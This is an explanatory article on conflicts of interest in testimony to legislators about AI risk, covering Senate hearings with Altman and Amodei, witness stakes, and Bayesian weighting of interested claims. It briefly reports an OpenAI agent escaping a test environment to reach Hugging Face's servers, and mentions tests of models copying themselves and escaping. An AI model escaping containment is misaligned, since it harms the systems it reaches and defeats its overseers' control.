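# Conflicts of interest in testimony about AI risk

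## Who testifies about AI risk, and what they stand to gain or lose

Risk testimony is what a witness tells a legislature or regulator about how dangerous artificial intelligence is, in a hearing, a written submission or a briefing. Officials rely on it heavily because much of the important information about a new model is known only inside the company that built it. The best-informed people work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the other people with useful knowledge own part of those companies, sell to them, take research money from them or campaign against them. Nearly all of these people stand to gain or lose from what officials do next.

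A US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024, and the witness lists show the difficulty. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, classified the witnesses by affiliation. Nine people testified at the three hearings on general rules for the technology. Five were executives, from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. Leach puts two more, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, under both academia and industry. That leaves the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, and Russell, like Bengio, had already signed a public letter asking laboratories to pause the training of stronger models. (Leach's totals for the whole series disagree, 21 witnesses in one place and sixteen in another, so the count by hearing is safer.)

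### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), Dennis Thompson described it as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", as quoted in Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003). The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve; Thompson's examples are a patient's welfare and the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the person wants, such as money. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine kept this structure but referred to a risk of undue influence instead of a tendency. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances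 that creates a risk" that the secondary interest will unduly influence judgement or actions regarding the primary one.

The change matters for witnesses because a risk of this kind is a fact about a person's situation. An outsider can often establish it from a payroll or a share register, and it exists whether or not the money affects the person's judgement. The committee rejected the usual protest that a professional of good reputation would never let money sway a decision. It replied that outsiders cannot reliably read motives, and that many professional decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on several sides. Forecasts about AI fit that description at least as well as prescriptions do.

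Secondary interests are mostly legitimate, and they go well beyond money. The National Academies committee lists professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, and the committee expressly declined to call it more corrupting. (Whether a sincere belief about AI belongs on the list is a matter of dispute.)

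The primary interest in risk testimony is an accurate account of the danger, and the medical model of conflicts of interest fits some witnesses better than others. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, uses a definition from Davis and Stark in which one person must exercise judgement on another's behalf. An academic adviser plainly owes officials that judgement. A chief executive also has duties to the company. Even if everyone in the room knows this, legislators who ask how likely a catastrophe is want the executive's expert judgement as well as the company's position, and to that extent the executive has a conflict too.

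A conflict of interest is different from bias, lying and error, though accusers often confuse them. Suppose an executive with a large shareholding tells a committee that a new model cannot help anyone build a weapon. The shareholding is a conflict even if the statement is true. If the shareholding led the executive to interpret ambiguous test results favorably, that is bias, which the executive may not notice. If the executive had seen results that showed the opposite, the statement is a lie. If careful testers missed something, the statement is an error, and would be one even if the executive owned no shares.

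Regulatory capture concerns the resulting rule, not the witnesses who testified about it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. They require a contestable account of the public interest, evidence that policy shifted away from it, and evidence that deliberate industry action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. By this test, an industry that merely benefits from a rule has not captured it. Unions and activists can also capture a rule. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture more loosely, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, and stresses that this includes rules that are too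 weak. Most of the AI policy experts in its 17 interviews, held in early 2024, worried more about weak or absent regulation than about excessive regulation, though none of them worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

### How testimony reaches officials

Testimony under oath in a public hearing is fairly uncommon. In the US House of Representatives, witnesses usually file a written statement in advance, summarise it aloud, and then answer questions from members, who have five minutes each. The chair may swear a witness in, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* most committees rarely do so, and sworn testimony seems to be more common at investigative hearings.

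An oath increases a witness's legal risk, but some unsworn false statements are also crimes. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) sets out the law. A witness commits perjury by wilfully making a material statement, under oath or an equivalent declaration, that they do not believe. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code covers unsworn falsehoods. It applies generally in the executive branch, but in Congress it applies only to administrative matters and to investigations or reviews. A company that knowingly files a false comment with an agency on a proposed rule therefore runs a legal risk that it may not run at an unsworn policy hearing.

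Neither offence covers an honest mistake. Under *Bronston v. United States*, a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads. Much risk testimony consists of forecasts, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the witness did not believe the forecast. The law can therefore punish a witness who lies about a test result, but not one whose stake has made an optimistic or frightening view easier to believe.

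The majority party also controls who testifies. In August 2026 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings on a series of AI security incidents, where the companies' chief executives would testify under oath and independent experts would also appear. But as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, a minority cannot convene a hearing or issue a subpoena. It can write letters, and the same members sent the companies written questions.

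Private briefings leave the least public record. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its GPT-5.6 model had broken out of a test environment and reached the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was due to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Warner's spokesperson would not give the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). Other meetings are partly private, such as the roundtable in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), where members of a House subcommittee discussed their own worries about the technology. Rival experts can answer a public statement, but not a briefing they did not hear about. Some industry influence comes before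 any briefing, through agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, compared with 13 for direct advocacy.

### Stakes by kind of witness

Witnesses have an interest toward alarm if they stand to gain when officials believe the risk is high, and an interest toward reassurance if they stand to gain when officials believe it is low. The entries below are typical, and many witnesses belong in two rows.

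| Witness | Financial stake | Career stake | Ideological stake | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab executive | Shares, company valuation, sales, fundraising | Position; a reputation tied to the company's strategy | Belief that this company should be the one to build advanced AI | Alarm if it leads to rules the company can meet; reassurance if the rules would stop its models |
| Lab employee with equity | Shares, sometimes most of the person's wealth | Promotion; future jobs in a small industry | Loyalty to the company's mission, or private doubts about it | Reassurance about the employer; alarm about rivals costs less |
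| Investor | Value of the portfolio | Record of past bets | Often a preference for fast growth and light rules | Mostly reassurance; alarm if rules would protect a firm in the portfolio |
| Chip maker | Volume of sales, exports included | Standing with customers and with government | Open markets, national technological lead | Reassurance wherever rules would limit computing power or exports |
| Academic with company funding | Grants, consultancy, a second post, computing time | Access to models and data | Belief in the value of the field | Often reassurance, or whatever suits the funder |
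| Academic without company funding | Public or foundation grants | Citations, public profile | Commitment to positions already in print | Toward the published position, whichever it is |
| Campaign group | Donations and grants | Staff jobs that last while the issue stays urgent | Strong and openly declared | Alarm if the group exists to warn; reassurance if industry funds it |
| Former employee | Any shares kept; the new employer's funding | A new role that may rest on the criticism | The reasons for leaving | Usually alarm; shares kept pull the other way |
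| Government official | Past holdings or a future industry job | Agency budget, party line | Views on growth, China and regulation | Alarm where it enlarges a mandate; reassurance where leaders have promised growth |

Executives attract most of the suspicion. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that their own models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) described what they could gain, pointing to upcoming share listings, the midterm elections and the chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of existential risk moves attention away from harms such as the military use of AI. These benefits are plausible and establish a conflict of interest, but they do not show that the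 executives gave the warnings to obtain them. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years. That fairly answers the charge that the listing prompted its position, though the company had a valuation to protect in those years too. An executive can also have a conflict without owning shares. Altman told senators in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but his position and reputation still depended on how the company did.

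Academics' ties to companies are harder to see from outside. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) traces technology companies' money through AI research and its conferences. It argues that the funding warps research regardless of intent, and does not claim that the companies mean to sway anyone. It notes that Google used much the same reasoning when it questioned critical work by a non-profit because Oracle, a competitor, had paid for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines a more specific case, an article in which seventeen authors urged policymakers to demand a high standard of evidence before committing to strong AI rules. Five of them, including a vice-president at Meta and several start-up founders, had company ties that the article did not disclose. Their interests aligned with the article's conclusion, but the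 twelve other authors also signed it, and it could be right.

Former employees of AI companies can seem neutral when they are not. Daniel Kokotajlo once forecast AI progress for OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he tells senators that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence in the company and partly to speak more freely. He puts the chance that AI companies automate their own research by the end of 2028 at about 50%, and asks for a large cut in the computing power they devote to that goal. Leaving a frontier developer usually means giving up money, which counts in his favour. But a non-profit that forecasts AI matters more to officials who find the forecasts alarming.

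Some people are both officials and investors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science advisory council, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", ABC News reported.

### Why the direction depends on the policy

A witness's stake in a claim depends on what officials would do if they believed it. If a given policy is worth *v* to the witness and the claim raises that policy's probability by Δ*p*, the stake is the sum of Δ*p* × *v* over all the policies under consideration.

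An executive at a frontier developer may gain from the claim that models are powerful enough to need licences, but lose from the claim that they are dangerous enough to ban. As an invented example, suppose licensing is worth 10 units to the company, because it can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot, and a ban would cost it 100. If the statement "our models are dangerous" raises the chance of licensing by 20 percentage points and the chance of a ban by 1, it is worth 0.20 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = +1 to the company. If it raises the chance of a ban by 3 points instead, it is worth 2 − 3 = −1. A small change in the chance of a ban can easily reverse the result whenever a ban would hurt the company much more than licensing would help it.

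Both kinds of policy were under discussion in Washington in September 2026. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Nine days later, while technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act, lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The same warning could have helped either effort, but it carried little risk for the companies because a ban was unlikely. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described a president and a Congress in no hurry to regulate at all. If Congress had been close to passing the Sanders bill, the same warning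 would have been much riskier for the speaker and would therefore have deserved more credit.

According to Stanciuc, Altman told Congress in June 2026 to fund AI testing rather than require approval of each model. Someone who believes models are dangerous could still prefer testing on the merits, but it also lets the company decide whether to release a model.

The claim that AI is enormously powerful helps a chip maker sell chips, but it can also strengthen the case for export controls. William Dally of Nvidia told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone can send the software anywhere. He was arguing that limits would not work, without denying the danger. Campaigners for a ban need officials to believe both that the risk is high and that nothing milder will contain it, so a witness who calls the danger real but manageable with good testing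 can hurt their cause almost as much as one who sees no danger.

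## What AI company leaders have told legislators since 2023

AI executives discuss danger far more often in essays, open letters, interviews and policy papers than in hearings. But hearings are the best evidence of what they have told the US government, because senators can ask follow-up questions and the transcript records the answers. The Senate Judiciary Committee also customarily swears in its witnesses, so executives who testified at its 2023 hearings risked perjury charges if they lied, a risk most House witnesses do not face.

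### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Altman testified beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who had founded AI companies. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Altman is specific about remedies but rather vague about the danger.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read Sam Altman a sentence from Altman's 2015 blog post, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal guessed that this might refer to jobs and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs and was mostly optimistic. Gary Marcus then pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman still had not said what was. Altman said he feared that the industry would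 "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He did not tell the senators that AI might end humanity. Two weeks later, he signed a one-sentence public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He gave his strongest warnings in writing, where nobody could ask him how AI might cause extinction or how likely that was.

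He gave more detail on nearer-term problems. Voter manipulation was among his greatest concerns, and he thought strict rules should start with models that can change people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, such as tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other machines, and audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were for much more powerful future systems and that current models did not call for them. The scheme would so have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023, when its main product was GPT-4.

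Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such a regime. Altman answered that he loved his current job, and offered to send the senator names of people who would be. Everyone laughed, but people who worry about regulatory capture object to companies suggesting their own regulators. Marcus worried that companies could capture the agency as a whole, and that it might do little except burden small firms. Senator Josh Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that oversee them, and proposed letting injured people sue instead. Altman himself had acknowledged the risk to small firms, saying that a rule OpenAI could handle might be too much for a smaller company and that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders.

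Unlike Altman, Montgomery, testifying for IBM, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with disclosure and impact assessments for the riskiest uses. She told Senator Lindsey Graham that some tools might need a licence but that she did not think a new agency was necessary, though she later agreed, when Senator Cory Booker pressed her, that she could imagine the need for one. IBM sold AI to other businesses and had no consumer chatbot. Rules on use would have put much of the burden on whoever applied a model to hiring or lending, while Altman's rules would have put it on the few companies building the largest models. Altman's scheme would have burdened OpenAI more than Montgomery's, so a wish for light rules alone does not explain it, but it would also have given OpenAI official approval.

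Altman also rejected a six-month pause in training, saying that audits and safety standards mattered more than a set date. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman first said that it might slow American industry and let China get ahead.

### The hearing of 25 July 2023

Ten weeks later the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All three called the danger serious but differed on when it would arrive and what to do about it.

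| Witness | Timing | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Two to three years for biological misuse; somewhat longer for autonomous systems | Many more people able to mount a large biological attack | Secure the supply of chips and models; tests that a model must pass before release; public money for the science of testing |
| Bengio | Human-level AI in a few years, or perhaps a couple of decades | Malicious use, and loss of control over superhuman systems | Licences, audits and liability; as much spending on safety as on capability; research on defences against rogue AI |
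| Russell | No date, though many researchers see general AI "on the horizon" | Machines more powerful than people, with objectives nobody knows | A regulator; an emergency off switch; forced withdrawal of systems that cross set lines |

Amodei based his forecast on a six-month study that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts. He explained in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) that models at the time could supply some of the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon, but incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated the trend in capability and concluded that models might supply all the missing steps within two to three years. He described the findings only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. He had a good security reason, since a full account could have helped an attacker, but this left the public and rival experts unable to check the claim.

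The date was easier to check. Amodei told senators towards the end of the hearing to aim for 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024, according to the committee's second transcript, *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024). In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would give someone serious help in making such a weapon. This fits the forecast reasonably well, although Anthropic both made the forecast and assessed the model.

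Amodei wrote in his statement to Congress that rigorous standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary. This is the most useful sentence in the statement because it could have hurt his own interests. A chief executive raising money to build larger models gains little by saying it. He left the point out of his spoken opening, where he asked for much the same tests. Other parts of the written statement suited Anthropic better. He argued that working at the frontier put the company in a strong position to develop safety techniques, and he warned about powerful open-source models, which compete with the ones Anthropic sells.

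The professors were harder on the companies. Bengio did not want for-profit organisations to run the research on defences against rogue AI. Russell wanted recalls severe enough to put a company out of business, so that firms would have to understand their own systems. He also said that Americans had slightly overstated the threat from China, and that most of the systems he had seen there a month earlier were inferior copies. This weakened both chief executives' argument that heavy restraint at home would hand the technology to rivals. Bengio and Russell were not neutral either, since they had signed the letter calling for a pause. But neither represented a frontier developer, so their agreement with Amodei is better evidence that models need outside testing than his word alone.

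Hawley first asked who owned Anthropic. Amodei had not mentioned in his written statement that Google was an investor. Hawley cited press reports that Google had put in $300 million for at least 10 percent of the company, and Amodei called this broadly correct. He added that Google had no board seats and that the investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Nvidia's William Dally testified at the subcommittee's third hearing on general rules on 12 September (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023).

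### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

Just after the joke about running the agency, Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. In the most disputed answer of these hearings, Altman said no, that OpenAI paid him enough for health insurance, and that he had no equity in the company. Kennedy sounded surprised and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent.

Altman did have an indirect interest in OpenAI. From 2014 to 2019 he was president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups and had a stake in OpenAI. On a podcast in December 2024, he mentioned a tiny holding through an old Y Combinator fund and said he had since sold another, held through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia. He volunteered this, but more than a year and a half after the hearing and not to the Senate.

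Altman's 2023 answer came up in court in May 2026, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. When Altman testified on 12 May, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged the truthfulness of the answer because it left out Altman's indirect interests, according to The Mendocino Voice. Altman confirmed that he had an interest through Y Combinator, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. His lawyers then filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*.

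Musk, Molo's client, owns a competing AI company, so he had his own stake in making Altman look dishonest. But some of the criticism came from Altman's former colleagues. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, confirmed writing a memo in 2023 about Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever later supported Altman's return as chief executive to keep the company from collapsing. Altman told the court he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

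Altman's Senate answer was true in a narrow sense if he owned no shares directly, as he has said many times. A person with money in a fund does not own the shares the fund has bought. Under *Bronston*, that would be enough to rule out perjury. But Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity, without the word "direct", and a listener who was not a lawyer would probably have thought he had none through a fund either.

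Kennedy could reasonably have inferred, wrongly, that Altman would gain nothing if OpenAI became more valuable. How much this matters depends on the size of the holding. By the time of the trial OpenAI was worth $852 billion, so a 0.01% stake would have been worth about $85 million. But the company was worth far less in 2023, and a small stake in an old fund is a poor explanation for why a chief executive would ask for licensing. The omission is probably better evidence of Altman's lack of candour than of his reasons for wanting an agency.

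Altman also had larger investments elsewhere. On 8 May 2026, four days before Altman took the stand, James Comer (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to him about them. Comer was investigating whether executives use non-profits' capital to inflate the value of other companies in which they have an interest. He cited press reports that Altman had put $375 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company, in 2021, and had later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in it. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Comer also noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund.

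Comer asked for a briefing by 22 May on how OpenAI identifies conflicts. He also asked for its conflict policies and audit committee records back to 2015. He did not accuse anyone of a crime, relied mostly on newspaper reports and did not mention the Senate testimony. But Altman had already made the Helion investment when he spoke to Kennedy. AI data centres use a lot of electricity, so an investor in a power company can profit from the growth of AI without owning any of OpenAI. Kennedy asked about pay, and Altman had no duty to list his investments in reply. To find out what Altman stood to gain, a senator would have had to ask about everything he owned.

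### What changed by 2025 and 2026

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe in adopting a system of prior government approval. Altman said it would be disastrous. He asked for one light federal framework, saying it was hard to see how a company could comply with fifty sets of state rules. This was an argument for federal pre-emption, in which a national law stops states from making their own. He told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works.

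Altman had already raised the fear of losing to China with Welch in 2023. But that year he also asked for an agency that could refuse or withdraw a licence and for tests that a model must pass before release, which together amount to prior approval. He could argue that his agency would have been lighter than the European system Cruz described, but in 2025 he did not ask for a lighter agency. He also told the committee that the cost of AI would eventually converge with the cost of energy. That may well be true, but as an investor in Helion he also had an interest in senators believing it.

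Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to the House select committee on China in June 2025. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports and more government testing of models.

Most of what the chief executives said in 2026 was not testimony. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) reported that by April Altman and Amodei were both promoting sweeping policy ideas, including an OpenAI paper on industrial policy. In June Altman urged Congress to fund testing and not to require approval of each model, a position close to the one he took the year before. In July Amodei signed an open letter from 1,134 employees of leading AI companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".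 They did not ask anyone to slow down now. The letter came days after the same companies had been championing openness.

In September Amodei and Altman publicly called for regulation, including at a session of the UN Security Council, and said that models like theirs needed independent testing before release. This was close to Amodei's written testimony of 2023. Altman partly returned to his own position of 2023, when he had said that an agency should be able to revoke a company's licence. A call for independent testing is compatible with that position, but also with a system in which a company may release a model whatever the test results.

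Congress also took testimony that month from Daniel Kokotajlo, among others, but he spoke as a critic of the companies. House Democrats wanted the chief executives to testify under oath but had no power to summon them. The executives' most alarming statements to governments are therefore mostly ones that no senator has questioned them about under oath.

### How officials reacted

Senators responded enthusiastically in 2023 when AI companies asked for regulation. Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to plead for it. Blumenthal called the willingness to take part genuine, and both he and Booker mentioned earlier private conversations with Altman. Even Marcus, who had just told the committee not to trust the companies, said it was obvious from sitting next to Altman that his fears were sincere. The enthusiasm had some effect. By July Blumenthal's list of ideas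 included outside audits and licences for high-risk development, though Congress created no licensing agency. He and Hawley had also introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media platforms.

Several politicians responded to the warnings of 2026 with impatience. Senator Bernie Sanders thought the companies had done too little about their own fears, and in August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to demand that they pause development. State of AI's *Bernie Sanders Orders Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to Halt AI Development* (2026) has an overstated title, since one senator cannot order this and the letter came with no bill. Representative Ro Khanna called for a binding treaty with China and international inspections. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in late September that President Trump had shown little interest in pursuing safeguards.

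Some Republicans objected to the warnings. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Amodei in October, and on 24 October Axios published a report headlined "Washington's message to AI execs: Please shut up". In 2023 a chief executive who talked about danger had earned praise and an invitation to help write the rules. By late 2026 the same talk was annoying the party that controlled the government. Some government officials buy AI, set export rules and can create difficulties for a company, so the warnings had become riskier for executives to give and therefore somewhat harder to dismiss as flattery. They may still have pleased other audiences, such as customers and foreign governments.

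### Changed evidence or changed interest

Altman's move away from licensing is hard to explain as a response to new evidence about danger. OpenAI's models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, and he had told Hirono that licences were for more capable models. If he had based his requests on his estimate of the danger, they should have become stricter.

Other evidence might justify the change. A person can believe that AI is dangerous and still turn against licensing after learning that regulators are slow or that foreign rivals are close. The second reason became more plausible in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model nearly as good as the best American ones, so Russell's description of inferior copies no longer fit. Altman told Schatz that he had learned more about how the world works, but he did not say what he had learned, so his explanation cannot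 be checked.

OpenAI's interests had changed as well. In 2023 it led the field, and Altman could tell Booker that a non-profit controlled it. By May 2025 it had close competitors and was turning its commercial arm into a more conventional corporation. A delay before each release hurts a company more when a rival can launch first. Altman was also addressing a different audience. Blumenthal's subcommittee had wanted to create an agency, while Cruz's committee wanted to win the AI race, and both times Altman mostly agreed with the people who had invited him.

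Amodei is a useful comparison because he watched the same models improve and also had a company to finance. He asked for compulsory tests in 2023, and in 2026 he was still asking for tests before release. So the evidence did not force every informed executive to change course in 2025. Amodei also has an interest in the matter, because Anthropic presents itself as the careful laboratory, and a warning about AI helps a company with that reputation more than it helps most of its rivals.

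The calls of September 2026 are harder to judge because the evidence of danger and the companies' interests changed at the same time. The escape of an OpenAI agent in July should have made an honest executive more worried, but both companies also had upcoming share listings and a chance to shape the rules. The content of the requests is more informative than their timing. A frontier developer that wanted only to look responsible would have little reason to ask for a regulator that could keep its next model off the market. Altman asked for one in 2023, when it would not have affected GPT-4, and opposed prior approval in 2025, when his newer models were much closer to the systems he had in mind. This fits a change of interest better than a change in the evidence of danger, though a sincere fear of losing to China would look much the same.

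## How far a stake should reduce the weight of a claim

A senator who knows that Altman stood to gain from licensing still has to decide how far to believe him about the danger. Treating him as if he had no stake would be naive, but ignoring him would discard one of the few accounts from inside a frontier developer. The senator can use probability theory to find a weight in between, by comparing how likely Altman would have been to say the same thing if the danger were real and if it were not.

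### The discount in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the listener's odds that the danger is real, before and after the witness speaks. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the statement is if the danger is real than if it is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Hahn, Harris and Corner note in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional methods of evaluating arguments offer no guidance on the reliability of the person arguing, and they recommend the Bayesian approach partly because it can take reliability into account.

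A stake changes a claim's likelihood ratio. Suppose a disinterested expert would warn officials with probability 0.8 if a danger were real and 0.1 if it were not, a ratio of 8. A second expert knows just as much but benefits from warning, and so half the time warns whatever the evidence shows. This expert warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.55 if it is not, so the ratio falls to about 1.6. If the expert ignored the evidence nine times out of ten, the ratio would be about 1.08. A witness who would say the same thing whether or not the danger was real gives the listener no information about it, however much the witness knows.

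The discount applies to how far listeners move from their own starting estimate, but people often mistakenly apply it to the witness's number. A senator who suspects exaggeration might halve Kokotajlo's 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 to 25%. But if that senator had previously thought the chance was 30%, the senator would be less worried after hearing a warning. A colleague who started at 2% and did the same would jump to 25%, despite also distrusting Kokotajlo. Halving is even worse when an executive with an interest in reassuring people puts the chance of disaster at 2%, because the listener would end up at 1%, further in the direction that serves the executive's interest. The senators should instead ask how much more likely Kokotajlo was to say 50% if automation was close than if it was not.

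### A worked example

Suppose a regulator puts the probability of some danger at 10% before a hearing. The table shows what probability the regulator should assign after hearing each of three witnesses, who can either warn or reassure. The probabilities of warning are invented.

| Witness | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Regulator's estimate after a warning | Regulator's estimate after reassurance |
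|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Interest toward alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 2.7% |
| Interest toward reassurance | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 62.5% | 7.4% |

The regulator starts with odds of 1/9, or a probability of 10%. If the witness is disinterested, the warning multiplies those odds by 8, giving 8/9, or a probability of 47%. If the witness has an interest in raising alarm, the warning multiplies them by only 1.5, giving 1/6, or a probability of 14%. The same warning raises the regulator's probability by 37 percentage points in the first case and by four in the second.

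A warning is most persuasive when it comes from a witness with an interest in reassuring people, because this witness rarely gives a false one. But a stake has this effect only if it suppresses mistaken warnings more than correct ones. If it suppressed three out of four warnings at random, the probability of a warning would be 0.2 if the risk were real and 0.025 if it were not, and the ratio would still be 8 rather than 15. Selective suppression is plausible for an executive who needs strong evidence before saying something against their own interest, since correct warnings tend to have stronger evidence behind them. It is less plausible for a company whose lawyers block bad news of every kind.

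Now suppose the witness with a stake in alarm tells the regulator not to worry. This witness reassures with probability 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not, a ratio of 1/4, so the regulator's estimate falls to about 3%. A warning from this witness raised the estimate very little, but reassurance cuts it by almost three-quarters. Reassurance from the disinterested witness would cut it at least as much. People who speak against their interest are probably sincere, but they can still be wrong, and in this example even the witness who would like to warn misses one real danger in ten.

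Regulators often can't tell whether a witness has a stake in raising alarm. Suppose a regulator puts the probability of a stake at 50% and the prior probability of danger at 10%. The chance of a warning is then 0.85 if the danger is real and 0.35 if it is not, a ratio of about 2.4, so a warning raises the estimated probability of danger to 21%. This is well below 31%, the midpoint between the estimates for a witness known to have the stake (14%) and one known to be disinterested (47%), because the warning is also evidence that the witness has the stake. A witness with the stake warns 63% of the time and a disinterested one 17% of the time, so after a warning the regulator should raise the probability of a stake from 50% to 79%.

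In this example, learning that a witness has no stake is more useful than confirming that the witness has one. Ruling out a stake would raise the estimate from 21% to 47%, while confirming one would lower it only to 14%.

### Why a motive does not refute a claim

No warning in the table lowers the regulator's estimate below 10%. A stake in raising alarm can make a warning worthless as evidence, but the warning would be evidence of safety only if the witness were more likely to give it when there was no danger than when there was.

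Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Indiana University's *Arguments X*, a chapter of a textbook on reasoning, uses this term when the source is an institution and calls the same mistake *ad hominem* when the source is a person. One of its examples of *ad hominem* is pointing out that the speaker would profit if the claim were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose own studies show that their pollution is within the legal limit. The studies may be sound even though they serve the owners' interests.

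Still, the owners' interests presumably matter to some degree. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss Wilma, who argues that reports of acid rain exaggerate the problem. Bob points out that she sits on the board of a coal company. They think Bob's point is reasonable, especially if Wilma had not disclosed her position, because it shifts the burden of proof onto her. But she must be able to meet that burden, for example by citing an independent investigation that reached the same conclusion. People tend to treat a charge like Bob's as settling the argument, which Krabbe and Walton consider the main danger.

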